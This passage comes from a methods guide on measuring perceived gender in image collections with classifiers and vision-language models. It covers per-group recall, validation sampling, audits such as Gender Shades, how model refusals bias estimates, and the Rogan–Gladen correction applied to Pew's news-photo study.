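| Face++ (image search) | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Names and images, first version | 95% | 89% | 92% |
| Names and images, second version | 94% | 88% | 91% |

Genderize, an online service that assigns gender by looking up first names, was right at least 95% of the time for each of its two labels, women and men. Most of its lost accuracy therefore came from names it could not label, and the images provided labels for many of those people.

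*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes the M3 model, which combined the username, screen name, biography and picture from a Twitter profile and worked in 32 languages. The training labels came largely from phrases people had written about themselves, such as "mother of two wonderful kids". The researchers replaced the revealing word with a blank marker so that the model had to learn from the rest of the profile.

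The researchers had few labelled profiles in most languages, so they used a classifier that took only pictures as input to label millions more. They trained the text classifier on the most confident of these labels, then used it to produce further labels for the combined model. During training, they also hid each of the four inputs a quarter of the time so that the model would still work when a profile had no picture or biography.

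Wang and colleagues designed M3 to estimate how many women and men use Twitter, and extra text helps with that task. The same text could distort a study of how viewers perceive a picture. If a biography says "mother", a model that combines text and images may label a blurred profile picture "woman" even though most viewers would see a man if shown only the picture. M3 also has only two gender categories, although its developers recommend reading its score as a position on a continuum.

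### Asking a vision-language model

With a vision-language model, researchers can change the categories without any training by rewriting the question, for example to add "unclear". Recent models do well when asked to choose between two genders. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models on this task using images from Casual Conversations, a pair of video collections made for testing AI systems. Each test used 120 women and 120 men.

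| Model | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3n (Google) | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni (Alibaba) | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | 95.4% | 48.8% |

Phi-4's accuracy fell from 95% on one collection of photographs to the level of guessing on a similar one. Testing it only on the first collection would not have revealed this drop.

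*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that hiding a tenth of the objects in test images, or slightly blurring the background, shifted standard measures of gender bias in vision-language models by up to 175%. Researchers should therefore test a model on the kind of pictures the study will use, whether cropped faces or whole scenes.

Repeatability depends on where the model runs. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) used language models to infer gender and race from names, which raises the same practical problems as using images. When two commercial models were given the same 200 names again, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated all its labels and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated 99.5% of them. But a company can update or retire a model, so another team may be unable to repeat the study a year later. A smaller model that ran on the researchers' own computer reproduced all its labels for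 2,000 names, and the researchers can keep that model indefinitely. The commercial models cost about $28 for roughly 40,000 names each. Processing images generally costs more than processing names, but far less than paying human coders.

### How three models labelled LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, combined several of these instruments. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million web images with captions, which developers use to train image software. The researchers wanted to know how women and men appear in it, and they labelled perceived gender as follows:

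1. A detector drew boxes around people. The team discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because tests on 1,286 shrunken pictures had shown that software no longer matched human labels reliably below that size. About 200 million boxes remained.
2. Three small vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes. Each could answer that only men were visible, only women, both, or that the gender was unclear. The instructions told the models to name a gender only if they were sure. The team shuffled the order of the answers because some models favour a particular letter.
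3. The team selected 25,000 boxes for each answer, almost all of them boxes on which three models had agreed. One of the original models hardly ever answered "both", so a fourth model replaced it for that category.
4. They used 80,000 of these boxes to train a classifier, 10,000 to choose the best version and 10,000 to test it.
5. The finished classifier labelled all 200 million boxes.
6. Two people checked the labels on 648 images.

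The classifier scored 97.2% on the test in step 4, but the reference labels in that test came from the models. The three original models had agreed on only 73% of the 3 million boxes, so the test left out most of the hard cases. On two collections with human labels, Phase and FACET, the classifier scored 95% and 90%. Girrbach and colleagues blame the lower score on errors in FACET's labels, since several other models disagreed with 10% to 13% of the labels and some of the labels looked wrong on inspection. They may be right, but different models can also make the same mistake.

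The human check is better evidence. Among the 648 images, the checkers found no woman labelled as a man or man labelled as a woman. They did find people whose bodies were mostly hidden and whom the classifier had labelled from their clothing, where a human coder would have answered "unclear". A sample of that size can't rule out rare errors. If the classifier confused women and men in 0.5% of its labels, or a million people out of 200 million, a random sample of 648 would still have about a 4% chance of containing no such error.

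Finding the people in the images caused more problems than labelling them. In a separate check of 200 images, 10% had a box around something that was not a person and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

A social scientist with half a million photographs could use the same method on a smaller scale. The main change should be to the test, in which people should label a random sample of all the boxes, including those on which the models disagreed.

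### When a model refuses

Vision-language models sometimes decline to label a person. Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4V to label 630 faces and varied only how the prompt described the user. When the prompt described the user as transgender or non-binary, the model refused between 18% and 56% of the time, depending on the race mentioned. It refused much less often when the prompt described the user as a woman or a man. GPT-4V is now obsolete, but its refusals show that a detail unrelated to the picture can determine whether a model gives a label.

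Evidence from 2026 on how often models refuse is mixed because researchers have asked different questions. The four models that Elobaid tested never refused to choose between two genders for an image. But *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports frequent refusals on earlier tests of social bias, in an experiment that included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models open questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the questions about Asian people, while the other five models answered normally. When Girrbach and colleagues used Phi-3.5-Vision to label gender, its answers matched those of their other two models well. Models probably refuse narrow questions with a fixed list of answers less often than open ones.

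Refusals can also vary between identical requests. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked models to alter pictures of people and sent each request five times. The same request sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

Refusals bias a study if they are more common for some people than for others. Suppose a collection contains 500 women and 500 men, and a model refuses to label 10% of the women and 30% of the men. It labels 450 women and 350 men, so women make up 56% of the labelled faces even if every label is correct.

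Skipping hard cases can make a model look more accurate than it is. Pipal and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 10,000 Chinese first names, many of which both women and men use. It labelled only 8% of them, and 85% of those labels matched the gender of most people with the name. Genderize labelled 79% of the names, and 70% of those labels matched. On the 735 names that both labelled, each matched on 85%, so Haiku's apparent advantage came entirely from skipping harder names.

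The same study shows how refusals can distort a comparison between groups. Haiku labelled only half of the North Carolina voters whose race it was asked to infer, and those it left out were disproportionately older Black voters. The true difference in average age between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, but Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years.

Rewording the question does not reliably solve the problem of refusals. Pipal and colleagues tried four versions of their instructions, and every version that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy on the names the model did label. Using a second tool to label the missing names removed the bias from refusals but not the bias from wrong labels. With photographs, human coders can label the faces a model refuses. Three labels for each of 10,000 refused faces would cost about $1,250.

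## Measuring the errors group by group

A classifier can label 95% of a collection correctly and still mislabel a third of the older Black women in it, because a small group has little effect on overall accuracy. Researchers therefore need to calculate recall on their own images, separately for each group that matters to the study.

### Drawing the validation sample

The test uses a validation sample, a random part of the study's own images for which people supply reference labels. It has five steps:

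1. Draw a random sample of whole photographs, including those in which the software found nobody.
2. Add photographs that probably show people from small groups, and record how likely each photograph was to enter the sample.
3. Ask at least three coders to mark every person and record the gender, race and age group they perceive, without seeing the software's labels.
4. Compare the two sets of labels, and note whether the software labelled each person correctly, labelled them wrongly, declined to label them or missed them.
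5. Calculate recall for women and for men within each race, age group and type of image, such as portraits and crowd scenes.

Coders who can see a suggested label may accept it when a face is unclear, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. Luo and colleagues also recommend a diverse panel, because culture and background influence even trained coders. To measure errors on transgender people, researchers need self-reports rather than coders' labels.

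The sample should include the difficult pictures. Luo and colleagues drew 150 images for their test but kept only the 87 that showed a single face, so the test did not cover group photographs, in which faces are smaller and people partly hide one another.

Adding photographs of small groups to the sample, known as stratifying it, distorts the results unless the researcher corrects for it. Suppose software labels 20,000 faces "woman" and 80,000 "man", and a researcher checks 400 of each. Coders find 360 women among the checked faces labelled "woman" and 20 among those labelled "man". Recall for women appears to be 95% (360 of 380). But each checked face labelled "woman" represents 50 faces in the collection, and each one labelled "man" represents 200. The software therefore correctly labelled about 18,000 of 22,000 women, a recall of 82%.

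### How many people each group needs

If a classifier has a recall of $p$ in a group, and the researcher tests it on $n$ randomly chosen people from that group, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

To estimate a recall of 90% to within 3 percentage points, the researcher needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 385$$

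| Margin of error for a recall of 90% | People needed in the group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 |
| 5 points | 139 |
| 3 points | 385 |
| 2 points | 865 |
| 1 point | 3,458 |

These numbers apply to each group separately. If older Black women make up 2% of the people in a collection, a simple random sample would need about 19,000 people to include 385 of them, which is why stratifying matters. A study with two genders, four racial groups and three age groups has 24 combinations, so it needs 9,240 people to have 385 in each. At 12.5 cents per person for three gender labels, the labeling costs about $1,155. Researchers who can't afford it can merge groups or accept wider margins of error.

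The formula assumes that the people are independent of one another. Ten players in one team photograph share the same lighting and uniform, so they provide less information than ten people from separate pictures. The formula is also unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. If coders find no errors among 100 people, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

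The difference in recall between two groups is less certain than the recall of either group. With 385 women and 385 men, and a recall near 90% for both, the margin of error on the difference is 4.2 points. Many published tests are smaller. Elobaid found that Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labelled 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men in one collection, but 98.3% of women and 96.7% of men in another. Each group had 120 people, so the gaps were six people and two people, which is weak evidence that the model is more accurate for either gender.

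Some current studies check far fewer images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 AI-generated pictures, and one researcher reviewed 50 of them and agreed with 48 of the labels. That 96% agreement is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87% to 99%. The paper admits this weakness but argues that only an implausibly large error could explain its main result, that DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people male. This is probably true of the total. If half the people were women, DeepFace would have had to mislabel at least a quarter of all the pictures, and two errors in 50 make that very unlikely. But a sample of 50 can't rule out large errors in a small group, such as women with dark skin.

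### Gender Shades and later audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of this kind. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. They based the gender labels on names, titles and appearance. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial services.

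| Error rate in 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

People usually quote the contrast between 34.7% and 0.8%, which uses the highest error rate for each group and so compares IBM's rate for one group with Face++'s rate for the other. Within IBM's service the gap was slightly wider. Its overall accuracy was 88%, but it labelled about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women as men.

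Buolamwini and Gebru call their measure positive predictive value, another name for precision, but their figures are consistent only if it is recall. Women made up 44.6% of the portraits. If Microsoft's recall was 89.3% for women and 97.4% for men, its precision for women would be 96.5%, which they list as the true positive rate. The error rates in the table are therefore the percentages of each group that the services mislabelled.

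Better photographs from the European parliaments can't explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included 91 lighter-skinned people. In this set, Microsoft's service labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly, but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

These figures went out of date quickly. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) retested IBM's service in August 2018 on a close copy of the portrait collection. The service's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.5%, still far above the 1.5% for lighter-skinned women. IBM and Microsoft have since withdrawn their gender classifiers from public use.

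Owens, Freiburger and colleagues (2024), in *Face the Facts*, repeated the exercise with 1,492 faces from seven psychology collections, in which people had reported their own gender and race. Between December 2022 and May 2023, Amazon Rekognition labelled 98.4% of the faces correctly, Kairos 96.3%, Face++ 93.2% and DeepFace 72.5%. For Rekognition and Kairos, the overall difference in accuracy between women and men was too small to distinguish from chance. But all four tools were least accurate for Black women. DeepFace labelled only 20% of them correctly, so a researcher can't dismiss large errors in one direction as implausible.

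Owens and colleagues also made average faces to show what the mislabelled people had in common. Software located 106 points on each face, aligned the faces and blended their pixels. The average of the Black women whom Kairos labelled as men had darker skin than the average of those it labelled correctly. Such pictures can suggest a cause but can't establish one, because many features differ at once. Some also combine very few faces, because Kairos mislabelled 16 Black women and six Black men.

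Characteristics other than race and skin colour are also worth checking. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) reports that two commercial gender classifiers, Amazon's and Clarifai's, were about 7 and 4 percentage points less accurate for people with Down syndrome than for a comparison group. Keeping only high-confidence labels is a common way to reduce errors, but in this study a confidence threshold of 99% widened the gaps to 24 and 15 points.

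The way a researcher crops a face can create a gap in accuracy between women and men. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested models on nearly 2,000 faces, with equal numbers of women and men from seven racial groups. On tightly cropped faces, three conventional models, which write their answers one word at a time, had gaps of about 3 points or less. Diffusion models, which fill in the whole answer over several passes, had much larger gaps. MMaDA labelled 92% of men but 69% of women correctly, whereas LaViDa-Dream did 13 points better on women. When the crop included some background, MMaDA's gap vanished and LaViDa-Dream's fell to 6 points. Researchers should therefore crop the validation sample exactly as they crop the rest of the study's photographs.

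### People the software does not find

Software can also leave people out before it assigns any gender. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, using two sets of images of and by members of the US Congress. The first set was official portraits, each showing one politician in business dress, usually against a plain background. For the second, they collected 198,170 images that the politicians tweeted between January 2017 and June 2018 and drew a sample of 9,250, giving images with rare labels or from under-represented politicians a higher chance of selection.

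At least three crowd workers coded each sampled image. They marked whether they saw men, women, children or nobody, and chose which of five descriptive labels applied. Some labels were Google Cloud Vision's for that image and others were picked at random from its labels for other images, so workers couldn't simply approve them all.

In the portraits, Google's service detected a woman in 75.5% of the pictures of congresswomen and a man in 85.8% of the pictures of congressmen. In the tweeted images, it detected only 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men that coders saw. It rarely reported people who weren't there, with a false positive rate of about 1% for women and 2.3% for men.

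If a set of such images contained 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the service would find about 258 women and 453 men. Women would make up 36% of the people it found, rather than half. With the portraits' detection rates, the share would be 47%. A validation sample drawn only from detected people would not reveal this, because it would also leave out the women the service missed.

Google has since removed gender labels from its service. Dedicated face detectors miss fewer people than a general service that lists objects, but they can still miss some groups more than others. In the test by Owens and colleagues, Face++ failed to detect 13 women and two men, even though every photograph was a clear portrait. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) measured how often commercial detectors failed on degraded pictures. The relative error was 8.5% for lighter-skinned people and 9.7%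 for darker-skinned people, and dim lighting raised the error for everyone.

Detection and labelling errors compound. If a detector finds 80% of the women and the classifier labels 95% of those correctly, recall across all the women in the photographs is 76%.

### Labels that are correct but biased

Schwemmer and colleagues also found that a service can return labels that are all correct and still describe women and men differently. This can happen because a service labels only a small part of what an image contains. Google's returned about five labels per picture. In the portraits, which all showed people with the same job, women received an average of 5.3 labels about physical traits and 3 about occupations, compared with 1.8 and 4.7 for men.

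Google's service applied the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. Schwemmer and colleagues counted by hand and found that women were at most 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. The label was correct for the women, but it would have been just as correct for most of the men. They therefore call a service biased if it returns a label at different rates for women and men whose pictures contain the same thing.

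This kind of bias can produce a false finding. The service applied the label "girl" to about 5% of the images that congresswomen tweeted and 1.5% of those that congressmen tweeted. It also applied the label to official portraits of adult women, so part of the difference may come from congresswomen posting pictures of themselves. A researcher who took the label literally could conclude that congresswomen post more pictures of children even if they don't.

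Researchers also need to compare how often each label appears for women and for men, using pictures in which the two groups differ as little as possible, like the congressional portraits. Asking coders whether each label is correct won't uncover the problem. Services from Amazon and Microsoft showed similar patterns on those portraits, and Microsoft's also returned plainly wrong labels, such as "kitchen" for women who weren't photographed in or near one.

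Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that such services were unsuitable for research on gender. They also criticise another team studying legislators' pictures for removing all women and members of ethnic minorities from its data to avoid biased labels, which also made it impossible to study those groups.

### Ambiguous figures and the default to "male"

Vision-language models rarely mislabel the gender of people in clear portraits, but they must label it without the usual cues when a helmet or a turned back hides them. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured workers for each of 15 occupations. A person checked every picture and discarded any that showed the worker's gender.

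The researchers first asked four models to describe what the person was doing. Three almost never mentioned gender, while the fourth, LLaVA, sometimes called the worker a man. The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word.

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Pictures labelled male, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
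| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Make-up artist | 98% | 12–40% |

Guessing from employment statistics would have led the models to label most hairdressers and cleaners female, but they did not. Nor did they label most workers female in any occupation that mostly employs men, so the errors run in one direction, toward "male". Real photographs of obscured construction workers and nurses gave similar results.

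Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the pictures with lists of words associated with women and men. For florists and hairdressers, the representations in the middle layers were closer to the female words, but this female signal faded in the last layers and the models answered "male". Changing a nurse's clothes from blue to pink more than doubled the female signal. One model showed a milder form of the same pattern in a version that had not been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the default comes mostly from the initial training data.

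These pictures have no correct answer, so the results measure which gender the models default to, not an error rate. People also often assume that an unidentified worker is a man, so "male" may sometimes match the worker's perceived gender. The four models are small by current standards. The easiest precaution with any model is to allow the answer "unclear" and report how often the model gives it, since the forced choice produced most of the male labels.

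### Why errors differ between groups

Buolamwini and Gebru warned that skin colour might not itself explain the results of *Gender Shades*, because it might stand in for facial shape or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data. Muthukumar and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, tested the effect of skin colour by lightening the faces of 212 darker-skinned women and leaving everything else unchanged. Five more women received the correct label with one method of lightening, and nine more with a more realistic method. The researchers call the effect minimal. But IBM's service had mislabelled only about 35 of these women to begin with, so the more realistic method corrected up to a quarter of the errors, which suggests that skin colour probably played a small part.

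Hair length appeared to matter more. The service correctly labelled 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%). When Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the hair out of the pictures, the gap remained, and they conclude that hair was not the cause. But they had to use different classifiers for the cropped faces, so their experiment shows that a gap can exist without hair but doesn't rule out that hair affected the results from IBM's service.

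*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used artificial faces to separate the possible causes of error. The researchers generated grids of matched faces in which, for example, hair grew longer along one side and skin grew darker along the other, and asked people to record what they perceived. In two classifiers the team had trained, errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not on skin colour. When the team tested the same classifiers on ordinary portraits of parliamentarians, they again appeared to make the most errors on darker-skinned women. All four researchers had ties to Amazon, which sold a gender classifier. Classifiers may also respond differently to artificial faces than to real ones. The result is nonetheless consistent with the IBM team's finding that skin colour alone explains little.

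Unbalanced training data is the most common explanation. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained the same small network on three collections, including one they had built to balance age, race and gender.

| Recall by training collection | UTKFace | FairFace | Balanced collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
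| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

The balanced collection nearly closed the gap in recall between Black women and Black men, so training data matters. But recall rose by 17 points for the women and fell by 19 for the men, so balancing spread the errors more evenly without reducing them overall. The comparison is rough because Bahiru and colleagues split each collection into its own training and test sets, which means the test faces differed as well as the training faces.

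Which gender is mislabelled more often can depend on age. The network trained on UTKFace correctly labelled 85% of girls aged three to nine but 65% of boys that age. Among people in their sixties, it correctly labelled 68% of women and 94% of men. A study that combined all ages could find similar recall for women and men even though the classifier mislabelled many boys and older women.

If hairstyles and age cause many of the errors, error rates measured for Black women in one collection may not hold in another. Error rates from 2017 portraits of politicians are a poor guide to those for fashion photographs, or for family pictures from the 1970s, even if the classifier and the racial groups are the same.

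## Estimating the share of women in a set of images

Researchers who know a classifier's recall for women and for men can correct the share of women it reports with one line of algebra. But the corrected share can be very inaccurate if the recall figures come from too few pictures or from pictures unlike those being studied.

### The correction

Let $p$ be the true share of women in a collection, meaning the share that the reference labels would give if someone labelled every person. Let $s$ be the classifier's recall for women and $r$ its recall for men. The classifier correctly labels a share $s$ of the women, and it wrongly labels a share $1-r$ of the men as women. The share it reports, $q$, is the sum of the two groups:

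$$q = ps + (1-p)(1-r)$$

Rearranging gives $q = p(s+r-1) + (1-r)$, so the true share is

$$p = \frac{q + r - 1}{s + r - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The classifier in the earlier confusion matrix had a recall of 75% for women and 90% for men, and it labelled 36% of faces "woman". The correction recovers the true share of 40%: (0.36 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40.

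The same classifier can overstate the share of women in one collection and understate it in another:

| True share of women | Share labelled "woman" | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5% | +6.5 points |
| 20% | 23% | +3 points |
| 28.6% | 28.6% | none |
| 40% | 36% | −4 points |
| 50% | 42.5% | −7.5 points |
| 70% | 55.5% | −14.5 points |

When a collection contains few women, the classifier mislabels more men as women than women as men, because there are many more men to mislabel. When the share of women is high enough, the opposite happens. The errors cancel only when $p(1-s) = (1-p)(1-r)$, which for this classifier happens when women make up 28.6% of the collection.

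Overall accuracy doesn't show the size or direction of the error in the estimated share of women. In a collection where 40% of the people are women, three classifiers that are each right 84% of the time can give different estimates. The classifier above gives 36%. One with a recall of 80% for women and 87% for men gives about 40%, and one with a recall of 90% for women and 80% for men gives 48%.

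The correction fails when $s + r = 1$. A classifier with a recall of 60% for women and 40% for men labels 60% of both groups "woman", so its uncorrected estimate is 60% whatever the true share is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a test gives no information about the true share and that the formula divides by zero.

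The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point, because the formula divides any error in $q$ by $s + r - 1$. If both recalls are 98%, a one-point error in $q$ stays about one point. If they are 60% and 50%, it becomes ten points. Researchers with a classifier that weak would do better to replace it than to correct its output.

The formula can also return a share below 0% or above 100%. If recall for men is 90%, the classifier should label at least 10% of any collection "woman", even one that contains only men. A set of football photographs with only 6% labelled "woman" would therefore produce a negative estimate. In a small collection this may be chance, but in a large one it means the recall figures don't fit these pictures. Rounding the estimate up to zero, a common fix, hides this mismatch.

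### Pew's news photographs

The headline finding of Pew Research Center's Facebook study, that men appear twice as often as women, is based on uncorrected classifier counts. The researchers collected the pictures that 17 national news outlets posted between April and June 2018. Their classifier labelled 17,700 of the 53,067 faces it received (33%) as women and 35,367 as men.

Pew checked 998 randomly chosen faces and reported a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.92 for men. It did not report recall for women, but this can be estimated from the other figures. Online coders labelled 629 faces as men, though it is unclear whether that is out of all 998 faces or the 920 on which all three coders agreed.

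Suppose 629 of the 920 faces are men and 291 are women. The classifier correctly labelled 92% of the men, or about 579. Since 89% of the faces it labelled "man" were men, it must have labelled about 651 faces "man", including 72 women. It therefore labelled 219 of the 291 women correctly, a recall of 75%. With 629 men among 998 faces, the same steps give a recall of 81%.

| | 629 men among 920 faces | 629 men among 998 faces |
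|---|---|---|
| Recall for women | 75% | 81% |
| Corrected share of women in the study | 38% | 35% |
| Men for each woman | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Overall accuracy in the check | 87% | 88% |
| Share labelled "woman" in the check | 29% | 35% |

By this calculation, which is not Pew's, men appear roughly 1.7 to 1.9 times as often as women. The calculation does not account for sampling error, and rounding in the two published figures could move either result by about a percentage point.

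The evidence is mixed on which reading is right. Pew reports an accuracy of 87%, which fits 920 slightly better. But the classifier labelled 33% of all the faces in the study "woman", and a random sample should come close to that, which favours 998. Pew could resolve this by publishing how many of the women and how many of the men in the check received each label. The classifier's labels for the 78 faces on which the coders disagreed would also help.

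The correction matters more for some of the study's other results. If the error rates were the same for every topic, the share of women in posts about the economy would fall from 22% to about 20%, and the share in posts about entertainment would rise from 40% to between 44% and 47%. The gap between the two topics would be wider than Pew reported.

Pew also found that none of the 17 outlets showed more women than men. The share labelled "woman" ranged from 25% to 46%, and 46% becomes 52% to 56% after correction. At least one outlet may therefore have shown slightly more women than men, but confirming this would require checking that outlet's own photographs.

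Pew calculated the share of women in two ways. The first pooled all the faces, so a photograph of a crowd counted for more than a portrait. The second averaged the shares from each photograph, so every photograph counted equally. Both gave 33%, and the correction works for either, provided the classifier is as accurate in crowds as in portraits.

This correction does not work for the finding that 53% of the photographs with faces showed only men, because that result depends on every label in a photograph being right. If errors are independent, a photograph of three men has a 78% chance of receiving three "man" labels. None of these corrections can account for people the face detector missed.

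### Tests on generated images

To test a correction, researchers need a set of images whose true share of women they know. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, built several such sets from artificial faces. They hired online workers to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They then ran classifiers on the same images and compared the results.

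| Images | Average recall of the classifier | True share of women | Share labelled "woman" | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 97% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | 86% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| StyleSwin | 97% | 65.6% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | 99% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | 99% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

A classifier with an average recall of 97% underestimated the share of women by more than three percentage points. Its recall was 94.7% for women and 98.3% for men, and most of the faces were women's, so it mislabelled far more women than men. Teo and colleagues report this error as 4.98% because they divide it by the true share.

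They also labelled the faces by hair colour, and average accuracy was again a poor guide to the error in the estimated share. Two classifiers, each with an average recall of 88%, were run on the same StyleGAN2 images, in which 64.3% of the people had black hair. One gave an estimate of 59.9% and the other 56.6%.

Teo and colleagues call their correction CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. It runs the classifier on 30 batches of 400 images, averages the measured shares and corrects the average with the Rogan–Gladen formula, written in different notation. The study is valuable because it tests the formula on images with known labels. Across four classifiers, the correction cut the average relative error in the share of women from 8.7% to 0.9% for StyleGAN2, and from 8.2% to 1.1% for StyleSwin.

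Further tests used real photographs drawn in fixed proportions. When 90% of the people were women, a good classifier labelled 88.0% as women, and the correction raised the estimate to 89.9%. When exactly half were women, the classifier mislabelled women and men about equally often, so the uncorrected estimate was already within 0.1 percentage points of the true share and there was little to correct.

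Teo and colleagues also argue that classifier error casts doubt on earlier claims to have made image generators fairer, since some of the claimed improvements were smaller than the measurement error. This argument is weaker, because if the classifier has the same error rates on both generators, most of the error cancels when a researcher subtracts one share from the other. In their own re-test of one earlier method, the uncorrected share fell from 72.7% to 68.0% and the corrected share from 73.8% to 69.0%, so the improvement was almost the same size either way.

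The formula assumes that every image shows a woman or a man. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, labelled 6,000 generated images by hand and could not determine a gender in 12.5% of them. Some contained nobody, some showed several people and some showed only a person's back. Software that must choose between two labels assigns one even when an image contains nobody. None of the seven tools they tested measured the generators' gender balance accurately, although earlier studies reported that some of these tools agreed with people 98% or 99% of the time.

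Discarding uncertain labels made the estimates worse. One tool dropped every image for which CLIP's score was below 90%, which removed 81% of the clear images and overstated one generator's gender bias by 27%. Filtering the images before using CLIP to classify gender worked. One program rejected pictures without a clear face, and another rejected pictures with several people. The resulting bias scores were within about 1% of those based on human labels. A researcher can also keep the unclear images as a third category and solve three equations instead of one, using a validation sample to measure how often the software mistakes each category for each of the others.

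### Error rates from other pictures

The correction assumes that recall is the same in the validation sample as in the whole collection. This is true, apart from sampling error, if the validation sample is drawn at random from the collection, but it may not be true if recall was measured on other pictures.

Pew's classifier shows the risk of borrowing error rates from other images. It was right 95% of the time on held-out pictures from the collections used to train it, but only 87% of the time on the news photographs. If Pew had assumed a recall of 95% for both women and men, the correction would have lowered the share of women from 33% to 31.5%, whereas the check on news photographs implies that the share should go up.

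In the tests by Teo and colleagues, the classifier's error rates were similar on real and generated images. Its recall for women was 94.7% on real photographs and 94.0% on StyleGAN2's images, and its recall for men was 98.3% and 98.4%. But StyleGAN2 was trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits that supplied the real photographs, so the two sets were unusually alike. Few social scientists will be able to measure error rates on photographs so similar to the images they are studying.

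Reusing one set of error rates is especially risky when a study compares collections. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the same mathematical problem for language models that mark other models' answers right or wrong. In one simulation, $s + r - 1$ was 0.3 for the first model's answers and 0.6 for the second's. Correcting both with shared error rates gave a worse estimate of the difference between the models than making no correction. In a test on real exam questions, shared error rates made the better model appear worse. A researcher who compares two newspapers should therefore check a sample from each.

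There is another version of the correction, which uses precision instead of recall. It multiplies the share labelled "woman" by the precision for women, then adds the women hidden among the faces labelled "man":

$$p = q \times \text{precision}_{\text{women}} + (1-q)(1 - \text{precision}_{\text{men}})$$

Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) compare the two versions in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*. The precision version has the smaller average error when the validation sample is a random part of the collection. For Pew's photographs, it puts the share of women at 34% or 36%, depending on how many faces the 629 men came from.

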